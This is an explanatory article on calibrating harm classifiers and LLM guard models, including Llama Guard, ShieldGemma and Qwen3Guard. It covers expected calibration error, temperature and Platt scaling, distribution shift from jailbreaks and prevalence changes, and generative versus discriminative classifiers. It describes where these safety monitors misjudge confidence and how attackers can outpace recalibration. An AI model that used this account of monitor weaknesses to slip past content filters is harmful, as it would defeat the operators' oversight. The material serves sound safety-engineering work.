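# How far to trust a classifier's confidence that content is harmful

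## What a harm classifier's confidence means and how it is tested

A harm classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or safe. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers to screen both what users type and what the chatbot writes back. Older classifiers are small models built to moderate posts on websites. Since 2023 developers have turned to guard models, which are large language models fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to screen prompts or responses. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one, which Meta built on its seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. This guard model takes a written list of forbidden categories and a conversation as input, and its answer begins with "safe" or "unsafe".

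The classifier divides the probability between "harmful" and "safe" and picks the more probable label. In what follows, the score is the probability of "harmful", and confidence is the probability of whichever label the classifier picks. A score of 0.1 therefore means the label "safe" with confidence 0.9. Operators use these numbers to set a threshold for blocking, or to decide which items go to a human reviewer because the classifier is unsure (abstention). Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that it matters whenever someone uses the raw probability and not only the label. An operator who fills a review queue by confidence therefore needs good calibration, while one who only blocks whatever the classifier labels harmful can tolerate inaccurate probabilities.

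### Discriminative and generative classifiers

There are two routes to the probability of a label given a text. A discriminative classifier learns it directly: training adjusts the model until it predicts the labels of the example texts well, and the model never learns how likely the texts themselves are. A generative classifier learns how probable a text is among harmful texts and among safe ones, written p(text | label), and how common each label is, p(label). Bayes' rule then turns these into the quantity the operator wants:

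p(harmful | text) = p(text | harmful) × p(harmful) / [p(text | harmful) × p(harmful) + p(text | safe) × p(safe)]

Suppose a prompt is four times as probable among harmful prompts as among safe ones. If half of all prompts are harmful, the score is 4 × 0.5 / (4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.8. If only one prompt in a hundred is harmful, the same prompt scores 4 × 0.01 / (4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99), or about 0.04. Only the prevalence (the share of items that are harmful) differs between the two cases. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The log-odds of the score equal the logarithm of the ratio between the two text probabilities plus the log-odds of the prevalence. A discriminative classifier outputs this sum without giving the two terms separately.

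*Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains why a generative classifier built on an ordinary left-to-right language model needs one run for each label. The developer puts each label in front of the text in turn and measures how probable the text is after it. If the label comes at the end instead, one run is enough. Kasa and colleagues call this arrangement "pseudo-generative" because the model learns to predict the text in training, but its output is still the probability of the label given the text.

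Generative guard models are recent. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built LLaDA-Guard on a masked diffusion language model, which learns to restore hidden words from the words on both sides of them. To judge a prompt, LLaDA-Guard hides some of its words and measures how well it can restore them when given the label "unsafe", then does the same with the label "safe". Averaging over a few random choices of hidden words gives an estimate of the text's log-probability under each label. LLaDA-Guard assumes that harmful and safe texts are equally common, so it takes the difference between the two log-probabilities as the log-odds of harm. Its training combines a generative objective, which rewards the model for making the text probable under its true label, with a discriminative one, which rewards it for getting the label right. Any advantage LLaDA-Guard shows could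 come from either objective or from the two together.

### How a guard model gives a probability

Most guard models have no output marked "probability of harm". At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a raw score, the logit. To get a probability of harm, the user takes the logits of the two label tokens at the place where the verdict belongs, ignores all others, and rescales the two so that they add up to one:

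p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)]

If a guard model's logits are 4 for "unsafe" and 2 for "safe", rescaling them into probabilities that sum to 1 gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.88. The result depends only on the difference between the logits, which is the log-odds. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, used this rescaling for every guard model they tested, whether its label words were "safe" and "unsafe", "harmful" and "unharmful" or "yes" and "no".

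The rescaling discards how much probability the model gave to the two words combined. If the model gives 6% of its probability to "unsafe", 2% to "safe" and the remaining 92% to other tokens, the formula still returns 0.75. A guard model that has learnt to begin with one of the two words should rarely give other tokens this much probability, but the reported number doesn't show when it has.

Developers also adjust the formula. Google's guard models, introduced in *ShieldGemma* (2024), answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a text breaks a given rule. Their formula can include a temperature, which divides the log-likelihoods of the two words, and a constant that pulls the result towards one half, but the team used neither in the published tests. For an overall verdict, they took the highest probability across all harm types. This is a reasonable way to flag text, but it does not give the probability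 that the text is harmful in some way. If two kinds of harm were independent and each had a probability of 0.4, the highest value would be 0.4, but the chance of at least one would be 0.64.

Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe a guard model that flags a text when p(unsafe) reaches a threshold set by the customer. They suggest thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, with lower thresholds flagging more text. They argue that a competing family, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, offers no such control because its answer opens with "Safety:", so the first token doesn't give a verdict. That claim seems too strong, since Lek and colleagues report calibration figures for Qwen3Guard, and computing those requires a probability.

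A guard model is a discriminative classifier, even though it is built from a generative language model and generates its verdict, because it is used to predict the label given the text. Fine-tuning trains it to give the right verdict, and the verdict does not depend on how probable the text would be among harmful texts or safe ones. Lek and colleagues compared discriminative and generative classification using the same weights. They prompted LLaDA-Guard directly for the verdict word, as one would prompt Llama Guard, and compared these discriminative verdicts with the generative ones it gave by scoring the text under each label.

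### Calibration and expected calibration error

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days when she forecasts a 60% chance of rain. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) states the general rule that, for every score v a predictor uses, a fraction v of the items with that score must be positive. So if a harm classifier is calibrated, 80% of the prompts it scores at 0.8 are harmful.

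Research on neural networks mostly uses a looser definition of calibration, based on confidence in the chosen label. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The difference can matter for moderation. For example, a classifier might score 100 prompts at 0.1, of which 20 are harmful, and another 100 at 0.9, all of them harmful. It labels the first group harmless and the second harmful, both with confidence 0.9, and is right on 80 + 100 = 180 of the 200 prompts, or 90%. It is therefore perfectly calibrated by the looser definition, even though 20% of the prompts it lets through are harmful, twice the 10% their score implies.

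Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the gaps between confidence and accuracy into one figure. The evaluator sorts n labelled items into bins by confidence, and for each bin B compares the share of correct labels, acc(B), with the average confidence, conf(B). The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of items |B| in each bin:

ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |acc(B) − conf(B)|, summed over all bins

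Ten invented prompts show the arithmetic.

| Prompt | Score | Label chosen | Confidence | True label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | harmful | 0.55 | safe | no |
| 2 | 0.40 | safe | 0.60 | safe | yes |
| 3 | 0.65 | harmful | 0.65 | harmful | yes |
| 4 | 0.30 | safe | 0.70 | safe | yes |
| 5 | 0.90 | harmful | 0.90 | harmful | yes |
| 6 | 0.08 | safe | 0.92 | harmful | no |
| 7 | 0.95 | harmful | 0.95 | harmful | yes |
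| 8 | 0.03 | safe | 0.97 | safe | yes |
| 9 | 0.98 | harmful | 0.98 | safe | no |
| 10 | 0.02 | safe | 0.98 | safe | yes |

With two labels, confidence cannot fall below 0.5, so one bin runs from 0.5 to 0.75 and the other from 0.75 to 1. Prompts 1 to 4, in the lower bin, have an average confidence of 0.625, and three of the four labels are correct, a gap of 0.125. Prompts 5 to 10, in the upper bin, have an average confidence of 0.95, but only four of the six labels are correct, a gap of 0.283. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.125 + 0.6 × 0.283 = 0.22.

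The ECE depends on how the evaluator bins the prompts. The classifier is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper bin. If the evaluator puts all ten prompts into a single bin, these errors partly cancel, and the ECE drops to 0.12 for the same predictions. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, so it shows whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident there. Lek and colleagues add a coarser measure, the share of items that a guard model gets wrong with a confidence above 90%. In the table, that share is two in ten (prompts 6 and 9).

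A low expected calibration error (ECE) is weak evidence of a good classifier unless something else shows that the classifier can tell harmful texts from safe ones. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove that replacing all of a predictor's varied predictions with their average never worsens its ECE and often improves it. They show the same for every other calibration measure known before their own. In their example, the true chances of an event vary between one third and two thirds. A predictor that reports each chance exactly almost never gives the same number twice, so computing ECE without bins means comparing each prediction with a single outcome, 0 or 1, which gives an ECE of at least one third. A predictor that always answers 0.5 has an ECE close to zero on a large sample. Wide bins reduce this effect but don't remove it.

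### Calibration, accuracy and error ranking

The extreme case is a model that reports the prevalence as its confidence for every text. Ferrer and Ramos (2024) use this case in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* to show that a calibrated system can be useless. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) describes a variant in which the model always outputs 0.5. On balanced data, that model is perfectly calibrated but classifies no better than a coin flip.

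The table compares three hypothetical models on 100 prompts, 10 of which are harmful. Model A gives every prompt a score of 0.10. Model B gives each harmful prompt 0.55 and each safe prompt 0.45. Model C labels 90 prompts correctly with confidence 0.99 and 10 wrongly with confidence 0.95. The table's columns include error ranking, which measures how well low confidence identifies the items a classifier gets wrong, and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for safe; lower is better).

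| | Accuracy | ECE (ten equal bins) | Brier score | Errors among the ten least confident items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | one, on average |
| Model B | 100% | 0.45 | 0.203 | no errors to find |
| Model C | 90% | 0.086 | 0.090 | all ten |

Model A has perfect calibration and respectable accuracy, but it misses every harmful prompt. It assigns the same confidence to every prompt, so a human reviewer who looks at the "least certain" ten is picking ten at random. Model B makes no mistakes and has by far the worst ECE. Model C is overconfident, but an operator can catch all its errors by sending every prompt with confidence below 0.97 to a reviewer.

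Ferrer and Ramos recommend judging a classifier by proper scoring rules, which are measures, such as the Brier score, that reward accurate probabilities. Such a score splits into a calibration part and a discrimination part, which reflects how much the output reveals about the label. Model A's 0.090 comes entirely from lack of discrimination. Model B's 0.203 comes entirely from miscalibration, and stretching its two values towards 0 and 1 would remove nearly all of it. Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by one fitted number, does this without changing the order of the scores. Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration measures should be used only to diagnose a system during development, never to rank finished systems. The diagnosis is useful to a moderation team because a fault of scale is easy to fix, whereas no rescaling will make Model A distinguish one prompt from another.

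### Disputed labels and missing data

A classifier can give a score of 0.67 for two different reasons. Readers may disagree about the text, with two in three calling it harmful, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. Or the text may be in a dialect that is rare in the training data, so the classifier is guessing even though every competent reader would agree on the label. This is epistemic uncertainty. An operator cannot tell from the score alone which kind is present. More labelled examples would fix the guessing, but they would not settle the disagreement, which requires a policy decision.

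Disagreement among raters is usually lost before training begins. The ShieldGemma team sent each text to three raters and kept the majority verdict, so a two-to-one vote and a unanimous vote produce the same label. If thirty prompts each get two votes for "harmful" and one for "safe", the majority label is "harmful" for all thirty. A classifier that gives each of them 0.67 matches the share of raters who voted "harmful", but it appears underconfident by 0.33 in a calibration test that uses the majority labels.

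Qwen3Guard's test scores give an idea of how much text is disputed. Its developers added a third label, "controversial", which the user can count as harmful (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). Wang and Li list F1 scores for both modes; F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and 100 is perfect. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, the eight-billion-parameter version scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On the Aegis test set, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The model's weights are the same in both modes, and only the way disputed texts are counted changes. The people who labelled the two collections evidently used different thresholds for harm, so a classifier whose scores suit one collection will look miscalibrated on the other, however much data its developers add.

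### Three kinds of distribution shift

A classifier's calibration depends on the population of texts it is applied to. Ferrer and Ramos stress that a calibration test is always relative to a reference distribution, in practice a model of the data on which the evaluator expects to use the system. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier was trained or calibrated on and the data it is used on. In moderation, it is useful to distinguish three kinds of shift.

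The texts may change while the rule for labelling them stays the same. Jailbreak prompts, which attackers write to get past a chatbot's safeguards, are the standard example. Liu and colleagues point out that these prompts look very different from typical user input. In principle, a classifier that assigned the right probability to every possible text would stay calibrated. Real classifiers only estimate those probabilities, and their estimates are least accurate for kinds of text that were rare in their training data.

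The prevalence of harmful content may differ between training and use. Of the 13,997 prompts that Inan and colleagues collected for Llama Guard, 6,769 (48%) were harmful. Harmful examples are scarce in records of real use, according to *ShieldGemma*, so the share among prompts to a public chatbot is probably far smaller. The prompt from the example of Bayes' rule, which is four times as probable among harmful texts as among safe ones, should score 0.79 at a prevalence of 48% and 0.04 at 1%. If a classifier's scores are still based on the training prevalence when harmful content is much rarer, it will raise far too many confident alarms, even if harmful and safe texts each look the same as they did in training.

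What counts as harmful may also change. Llama Guard reads the list of forbidden categories along with the conversation. To prepare it for changes to that list, Inan and colleagues trained it on examples in which they had deleted the category a text violates and relabelled the text "safe". If a platform removes controlled substances from its list, the correct label for the same request for advice on growing cannabis changes from harmful to safe, so even a classifier that learned the old labels perfectly can get it wrong.

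Researchers disagree about how to use a classifier's confidence score when inputs differ from the training data. Some think a discriminative classifier is good enough if its confidence is rescaled using labelled data that resemble the data in use. Others think a classifier should model the text as well as the label, because this makes its confidence more accurate and its decisions easier to audit. The most sceptical think no single confidence score should be trusted in this situation, whichever kind of classifier produced it.

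## The case for recalibrating a discriminative classifier

Supporters of discriminative classifiers start from the operator's decision about whether to block a prompt. Suppose that letting a harmful prompt through is four times as bad as blocking a safe one. Blocking is then worthwhile when 4 × p(harmful | text) exceeds p(safe | text), which happens when the classifier's score, p(harmful | text), is above 0.2. A different ratio would move the threshold, but the decision would still depend only on the score, not on how common the text is.

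A generative classifier has to learn far more than this decision requires. To estimate how probable a text is among harmful texts, it must model spelling, grammar, topic and everything else that makes one text more likely than another, and much of this is the same in harmful and safe texts. On this view, developers should use the model's capacity to estimate p(harmful | text) and, if the resulting scores are too high or too low, correct them afterwards with a modest number of labelled examples.

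### Why log loss rewards the true probability

Developers usually train discriminative classifiers to minimise the log loss, also called cross-entropy. The loss on one text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the correct label. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.30 if it was 0.1.

Take a kind of prompt that is harmful 70% of the time. If the classifier scores all such prompts at p, its average loss on them is

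−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

For a text whose true probability of being harmful is 0.7, the average log loss is 0.69 at a score of 0.5, 0.61 at 0.7, 0.76 at 0.9 and 1.39 at 0.99. The loss is lowest when the score equals the true probability. The same holds for any true probability q, because the slope of the average loss at a score p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q. This applies to each text separately, so the classifier with the lowest possible average loss gives every text its true p(harmful | text). Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the squared error behind the Brier score.

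A developer can in principle get perfect probabilities without modelling the text, but training chooses from a limited family of classifiers. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that this limit alone can spoil calibration. In its example, each item is a single number and two labels are equally common. If we call the two labels "harmless" and "harmful", harmless items are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and harmful items evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of harm is then 0 below −1, 0.5 from −1 to 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression, a simple classifier whose log-odds are a straight-line function of the input, can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these three flat stretches, so its scores are wrong almost everywhere. It would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every item a score of 0.5, but training picks the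 miscalibrated curve because its log loss is lower.

### When training gives calibrated scores

Błasiok and colleagues also show that a classifier is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of its scores would lower its expected loss. For example, if only 70% of the texts it scores at 0.9 are harmful, changing that score to 0.7 would lower the loss. If 90% of them are harmful, 0.9 is already the best score.

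Real classifiers only approximately meet the condition that no adjustment to their scores lowers the loss, so Błasiok and colleagues bound the calibration error by how much adjustments can help. They consider only adjustments in which the correction never changes faster than the score itself, and they measure calibration error without bins. For squared error, the square of the calibration error is at most the largest improvement these adjustments can achieve. For example, if none of them lowers the squared error by more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01. They prove a similar result for log loss, where the adjustments apply to the log-odds.

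A deep network can make a gentle adjustment to its outputs in its last few layers, so a well-trained one should already have made any that lower the loss. This is a reason to expect better calibration from deep networks than from logistic regression. Błasiok and colleagues present the argument as a heuristic, not a theorem about real training. It also applies only to the expected loss on new texts, whereas training lowers the loss on the training texts.

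### Why a finite network becomes overconfident

Training loss and loss on new texts can diverge once a network labels every training text correctly. Multiplying all its log-odds by a number above one then always lowers the training loss. For example, raising the log-odds in favour of the correct label from 2 to 6 lowers a text's loss from 0.127 to 0.002. But the network still makes mistakes on new texts, and each mistake at log-odds of 6 has a loss of 6.0. If it is right on 90% of new texts, its average loss is 0.60 with log-odds of 6 throughout, compared with 0.33 with a confidence of 0.9 throughout. This problem can't be detected from the training texts because the network no longer makes mistakes on them.

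Guo and colleagues observed this overfitting in a 110-layer image classifier in 2017. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss on the same images got worse. They also found higher calibration error in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with a weaker penalty on large weights, but did not claim to have shown causes. Overfitting may not explain all miscalibration. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) cites theoretical work on logistic regression in which calibration does not simply get worse as the number of parameters grows.

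Recalibrating with log loss can remove overconfidence even if log loss produced it. Mattei and Loureiro explain that this second fit uses fresh data and adjusts only one parameter, which makes overfitting unlikely.

### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

All the standard repairs begin with a calibration set of labelled texts that the classifier was not trained on. The operator runs the classifier on these texts, then fits a function that turns its scores into better calibrated ones, without changing the classifier's weights.

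Temperature scaling divides every log-odds value by one number, the temperature T, chosen to minimize log loss on the calibration set. Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 calibration texts log-odds of either 6 or −6, which means a confidence of 0.998 in every label. If only 73 of the labels are correct, the log loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.73, or log-odds of about 1, so the best temperature is about 6. The operator then divides the log-odds of every new text by 6, and a text that would have scored 0.998 scores 0.73.

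Dividing the log-odds by a positive number cannot change their sign. A text scores above 0.5 exactly when its log-odds are positive, so every verdict at the 0.5 threshold stays the same. Confidence depends only on how far the log-odds are from zero, and division shrinks every distance by the same factor, so the error ranking stays the same too. A reviewer who checks the hundred texts with the lowest confidence will check the same hundred before and after.

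Temperature scaling can change verdicts at thresholds other than 0.5. A prompt with log-odds of 3 scores 0.95 before scaling and 0.62 after scaling with a temperature of 6. An operator who blocks at 0.7 would block the prompt before scaling and let it through afterwards. This is the intended effect if the operator chose 0.7 by weighing the harm of blocking a safe prompt against the harm of letting a harmful one through. If the operator chose 0.7 by trial and error on the old scores, the threshold needs to be reset.

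Finding the temperature is easy unless the classifier gets every calibration text right. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the log loss has a single lowest point as long as the classifier gets at least one text wrong. Otherwise, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, which pushes every score towards 0 or 1. Calibrating on too few texts can therefore make an overconfident classifier more overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 so that scaling can never increase confidence.

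Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, replaces the classifier's log-odds with a × (old log-odds) + b. The operator chooses a and b to minimise the log loss on the calibration set. Temperature scaling is the special case in which b is zero and a is 1/T. The b term corrects a classifier that leans towards one label, and it can also help when the prevalence changes. The table applies both methods to four invented prompts.

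| Prompt | Log-odds | Original score | Temperature scaling (T = 6) | Platt scaling (a = 0.5, b = −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.998 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| B | 3 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| C | 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| D | −2 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Platt scaling changes the verdict on prompt C from harmful to safe. It also changes the error ranking. The classifier was more confident about B (0.95) than about D (0.88), but after Platt scaling it is more confident about D (0.86, against 0.67 for B). Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling that never changes a verdict. With two labels, this is because a nonzero b moves some log-odds close to zero across zero, which changes the verdict.

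Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher old score should never lead to a lower new one. The operator sorts the calibration texts from lowest to highest score and gives each a starting value of 1 if harmful and 0 if safe. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the operator groups the two and replaces both with their average. The operator keeps merging and averaging groups in this way until no value is higher than the next. Suppose six texts score 0.20, 0.40, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97, and only the third and the last are harmful. The starting values are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The third, fourth and fifth texts merge into a group with an average of 1/3, so the new scores are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1.

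The method can correct errors that a single temperature cannot, such as scores that are too high in one range and too low in another. But three prompts that the classifier had labelled harmful now count as safe and have the same score, so a reviewer can no longer rank them. The last prompt gets a score of 1, meaning complete certainty, based on one example. These problems shrink with thousands of calibration texts.

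### What researchers have found since 2017

Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling the standard method. Their 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and scaling reduced it to 1.3%. Results on text were more mixed. On film reviews labelled positive or negative, the task most like moderation, scaling reduced ECE from 6.6% to 1.8% with a calibration set of only 872 reviews, and isotonic regression reduced it to 1.7%. On news articles in 20 categories, scaling reduced ECE from 8.0% to 4.1%. On Reuters articles, where ECE was already 0.9%, scaling made no real difference. The text classifiers were small networks that predate large language models.

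Guo and colleagues also reported that calibration was getting worse as networks became larger and more accurate, but that trend did not last. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image models from 16 families and found that some of the newest were both highly accurate and well calibrated. These models were still better calibrated than older ones after the team applied temperature scaling to all of them. A single temperature removes average overconfidence or underconfidence, and the remaining errors evidently differ between designs.

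The reason the newer models do better is less clear. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that developers now train on such large datasets that lowering the training loss is almost the same as lowering the loss on new data. Minderer and colleagues found little sign of this when they varied the data used for pretraining, the broad first stage of training. One model had an ECE of about 1.8% after temperature scaling whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. All versions then finished training on the same 1.3 million images, so the explanation could still hold for that stage.

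The last stage of training is also the likely weak point of guard models. Mattei and Loureiro cite research in which language models were fairly well calibrated after pretraining but lost some of that calibration through reinforcement learning (training by reward) and step-by-step reasoning. Developers often fine-tune guard models on small datasets. Llama Guard's had fewer than 14,000 prompts, so its fine-tuning was closer to the training of the 2017 image classifiers than to the pretraining of a language model. Some overconfidence is therefore to be expected, and on this view it is an error in the scale of the confidence scores that the operator can correct.

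*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that developers should leave calibration until after training. Like the Brier score, the log loss has a calibration part, which rescaling can reduce, and a discrimination part, which the paper calls refinement error. Berta and colleagues found that the two parts reach their lowest points at different times in training, so a developer who stops when the total loss on held-out data is lowest gets a model that minimizes neither. They instead apply temperature scaling after each pass through the training data, stop when the loss after scaling is lowest, and then calibrate the chosen model. The paper reports that this gave a lower final loss across several kinds of model and data.

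### Calibration during training

Other researchers try to prevent overconfidence from developing. Xie, Tang and colleagues observed in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) that ECE is often lowest early in training and then rises while accuracy improves only a little. Their method, Early Uncertainty Anchored calibration, saves a frozen copy of the model from that early stage and adds two penalties to the usual log loss. One of them grows as the model's probabilities for a training example move away from those of the frozen copy, which discourages the model from becoming certain about examples where its early predictions were uncertain.

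The other penalty uses the frozen copy's features, the internal numbers from which it computes its answer. For each class, the method averages the features of the training examples, giving more weight to examples where the frozen copy gave the correct label a high probability. It then compares each example with these class averages and turns the similarities into target probabilities, so an example that lies between two classes gets an uncertain target. The penalty grows as the model's prediction moves away from the target. Each penalty has a weight between 0.1 and 0.3, compared with 1 for the log loss.

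The team tested the method on image classification and on multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Meta, on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions with only 1,119 training examples. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an accuracy of 81.3% and an ECE of 17.2%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 98.5%. The new method reduced ECE to 3.6%, while accuracy fell slightly to 80.9%. On an easier set of science questions, it reduced ECE from 6.5% to 1.7%.

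Both penalties helped on ARC-Challenge, where either one alone left an ECE above 7%. The best frozen copy was Llama3-8B before any fine-tuning, while a copy from late in fine-tuning gave an ECE of 9.7%. This fits the idea that fine-tuning destroys calibration that the pretrained model already had.

These results do not show that the method is better than temperature scaling, because Xie and colleagues did not compare the two. Temperature scaling takes much less compute and works on a model that someone else has trained. Berta and colleagues cite an earlier finding that changes to the training loss improved calibration before rescaling but not after it. Xie and colleagues also did not test harm classifiers. Their results give an operator who already has a guard model no strong reason to retrain it before trying temperature scaling.

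### The need for labelled data that resemble real use

The case for recalibration depends on having labelled texts that resemble those the classifier will be used on. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, calibration and test data all come from the same distribution. A temperature fitted on ordinary chatbot prompts corrects the average overconfidence on such prompts, but it may be wrong for jailbreaks or for a language missing from the calibration set. Changing the training method does not remove this problem. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the easier science questions and tested it on common-sense questions, their method reduced the ECE from 25.4% but still left it at 12.5%.

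Supporters can reply that a moderation service receives new texts every day, so instead of relying on old data it can have people label a sample each week and fit the temperature again. The fitting takes a fraction of a second, according to Guo and colleagues, and does not change the classifier's weights. Labelling a few hundred texts costs far less than building and running a model of all the texts that users might write.

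This is a good reply for gradual change, provided the operator samples carefully. Texts from the review queue are a poor calibration set on their own because they were selected for low confidence, so they leave out the mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence. A random sample avoids this bias but may contain very few harmful texts. If one prompt in a hundred is harmful, a sample of 500 will contain about five. The classifier might label all 500 correctly, in which case an unrestricted temperature falls towards zero. The operator can include more high-scoring texts and correct for their over-representation when fitting, but this takes more labels and more care. Even then, the labels describe last week's traffic, and an attacker can use a new kind of jailbreak before the next sample is ready.

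## The case for modelling the text as well as the label

When a new kind of attack appears, an operator has few labelled examples of it. Supporters of generative classifiers argue that discriminative training wastes some of the information in those examples because it doesn't model how harmful or safe texts are written. Opponents cite the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice never to solve a more general problem, here modelling the text, as a step towards a narrower one, here predicting the label. The better approach depends on how good the model of the text is and how many examples there are.

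### Learning from few examples

Efron (1975) calculated how much a generative classifier can gain when its model is correct. In his setting, each item is a list of measurements that follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution within each class. The two classes have different averages but the same spread and correlations. The generative method, linear discriminant analysis, estimates the averages and the shared spread, then uses them to calculate the best boundary between the classes. Logistic regression fits the same kind of boundary but assumes nothing about how the measurements are distributed.

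Efron compared logistic regression with the generative method by their excess error, the amount by which a method's error rate exceeds the lowest possible rate. He found logistic regression typically between one half and two thirds as effective as the generative method. Lee and Wang explain in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?* that on large samples the excess error of both methods is inversely proportional to the number of examples. So if the generative method needs 1,000 labelled items to reach a given error rate, logistic regression typically needs 1,500 to 2,000.

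No normal distribution describes text, so a classifier for text will always have a partly wrong model. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, studied this case with naive Bayes, a generative classifier that treats the features of an item as independent of each other once the label is known. For text, the features can be words. The log-odds of harm are then a sum with one term for each word and one for the prevalence:

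log-odds = Σ log [p(word | harmful) / p(word | safe)] + log [p(harmful) / p(safe)]

Logistic regression also adds up one weight per word and a constant. Naive Bayes gets each weight by counting how often the word occurs under each label, whereas logistic regression chooses all the weights together so that the sum predicts the labels well.

Ng and Jordan prove that, with unlimited data, logistic regression has an error rate no higher than that of naive Bayes. Their proof concerns a version of logistic regression that minimises the number of training errors, so with unlimited data it finds the weights with the lowest possible error rate. Naive Bayes calculates its weights from word counts, and these may not be the weights that minimise errors.

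With little training data, naive Bayes can be more accurate than logistic regression. For n features, logistic regression needs a number of examples proportional to n to come close to its final error rate, but naive Bayes may need only a number proportional to log n to come close to its own. This is because naive Bayes estimates each word's frequency separately, and the chance that any one estimate is badly wrong falls exponentially as examples accumulate. Increasing the vocabulary from 1,000 words to 1,000,000 multiplies n by a thousand but only doubles log n.

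This result holds only if enough of the features carry information about the label and neither label is too rare. The second condition is a problem in moderation, where a random sample of prompts may contain too few harmful ones to estimate their word frequencies.

Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 small datasets. Naive Bayes was usually more accurate when there were few training examples, and logistic regression became more accurate than naive Bayes as examples were added. In a few cases logistic regression didn't catch up, probably because the dataset was too small.

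Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, repeated these experiments and doubted that the pattern holds for generative classifiers in general. On the eight datasets with continuous measurements, they also tried a generative classifier that allows for correlations between features. It generally beat logistic regression on small training sets and roughly matched it on large ones. The higher final error in Ng and Jordan's comparison seems to come largely from the assumption of independence. They conclude that the choice between the two kinds of classifier should depend on whether one has more confidence in the model of the label given the features or in the model of both together.

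### Scoring a text under each label

A language model offers a much better model of text than naive Bayes, because it predicts each token from the tokens before it. With a label in front of the text, the log-probability of the whole text, its log-likelihood, is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log p(text | label) = Σ log p(token | label, earlier tokens)

The classifier adds the logarithm of each label's prevalence to that label's sum and picks the label with the higher total.

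In *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues (2017) tested this approach with LSTMs, networks that process a text word by word and store information about earlier words. One generative version had a separate network for each label. Another used a single network for all labels and gave it a learned code for the label at every word. The discriminative version used an LSTM to process the text and then predicted the label. The table gives each version's accuracy, in per cent, after training on between 115,000 and 1.4 million texts.

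| Collection | Naive Bayes | Generative, separate networks | Generative, shared network | Discriminative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 topics) | 90.0 | 90.7 | 90.6 | 92.1 |
| Sogou news (5 topics) | 86.3 | 93.5 | 90.3 | 94.9 |
| Yelp reviews (2 labels) | 86.0 | 90.0 | 88.2 | 92.6 |
| Yelp reviews (5 labels) | 51.4 | 51.9 | 52.7 | 59.6 |
| DBPedia articles (14 subjects) | 96.0 | 94.8 | 95.4 | 98.7 |
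| Yahoo questions (10 topics) | 68.7 | 70.5 | 69.3 | 73.7 |

The discriminative network performed best on every collection. But when the team trained on only 5 to 1,000 examples per label, the shared generative network did better in almost every comparison on all the collections except AG News. Ng and Jordan's pattern therefore appeared again in networks far more complex than the classifiers their proof covers.

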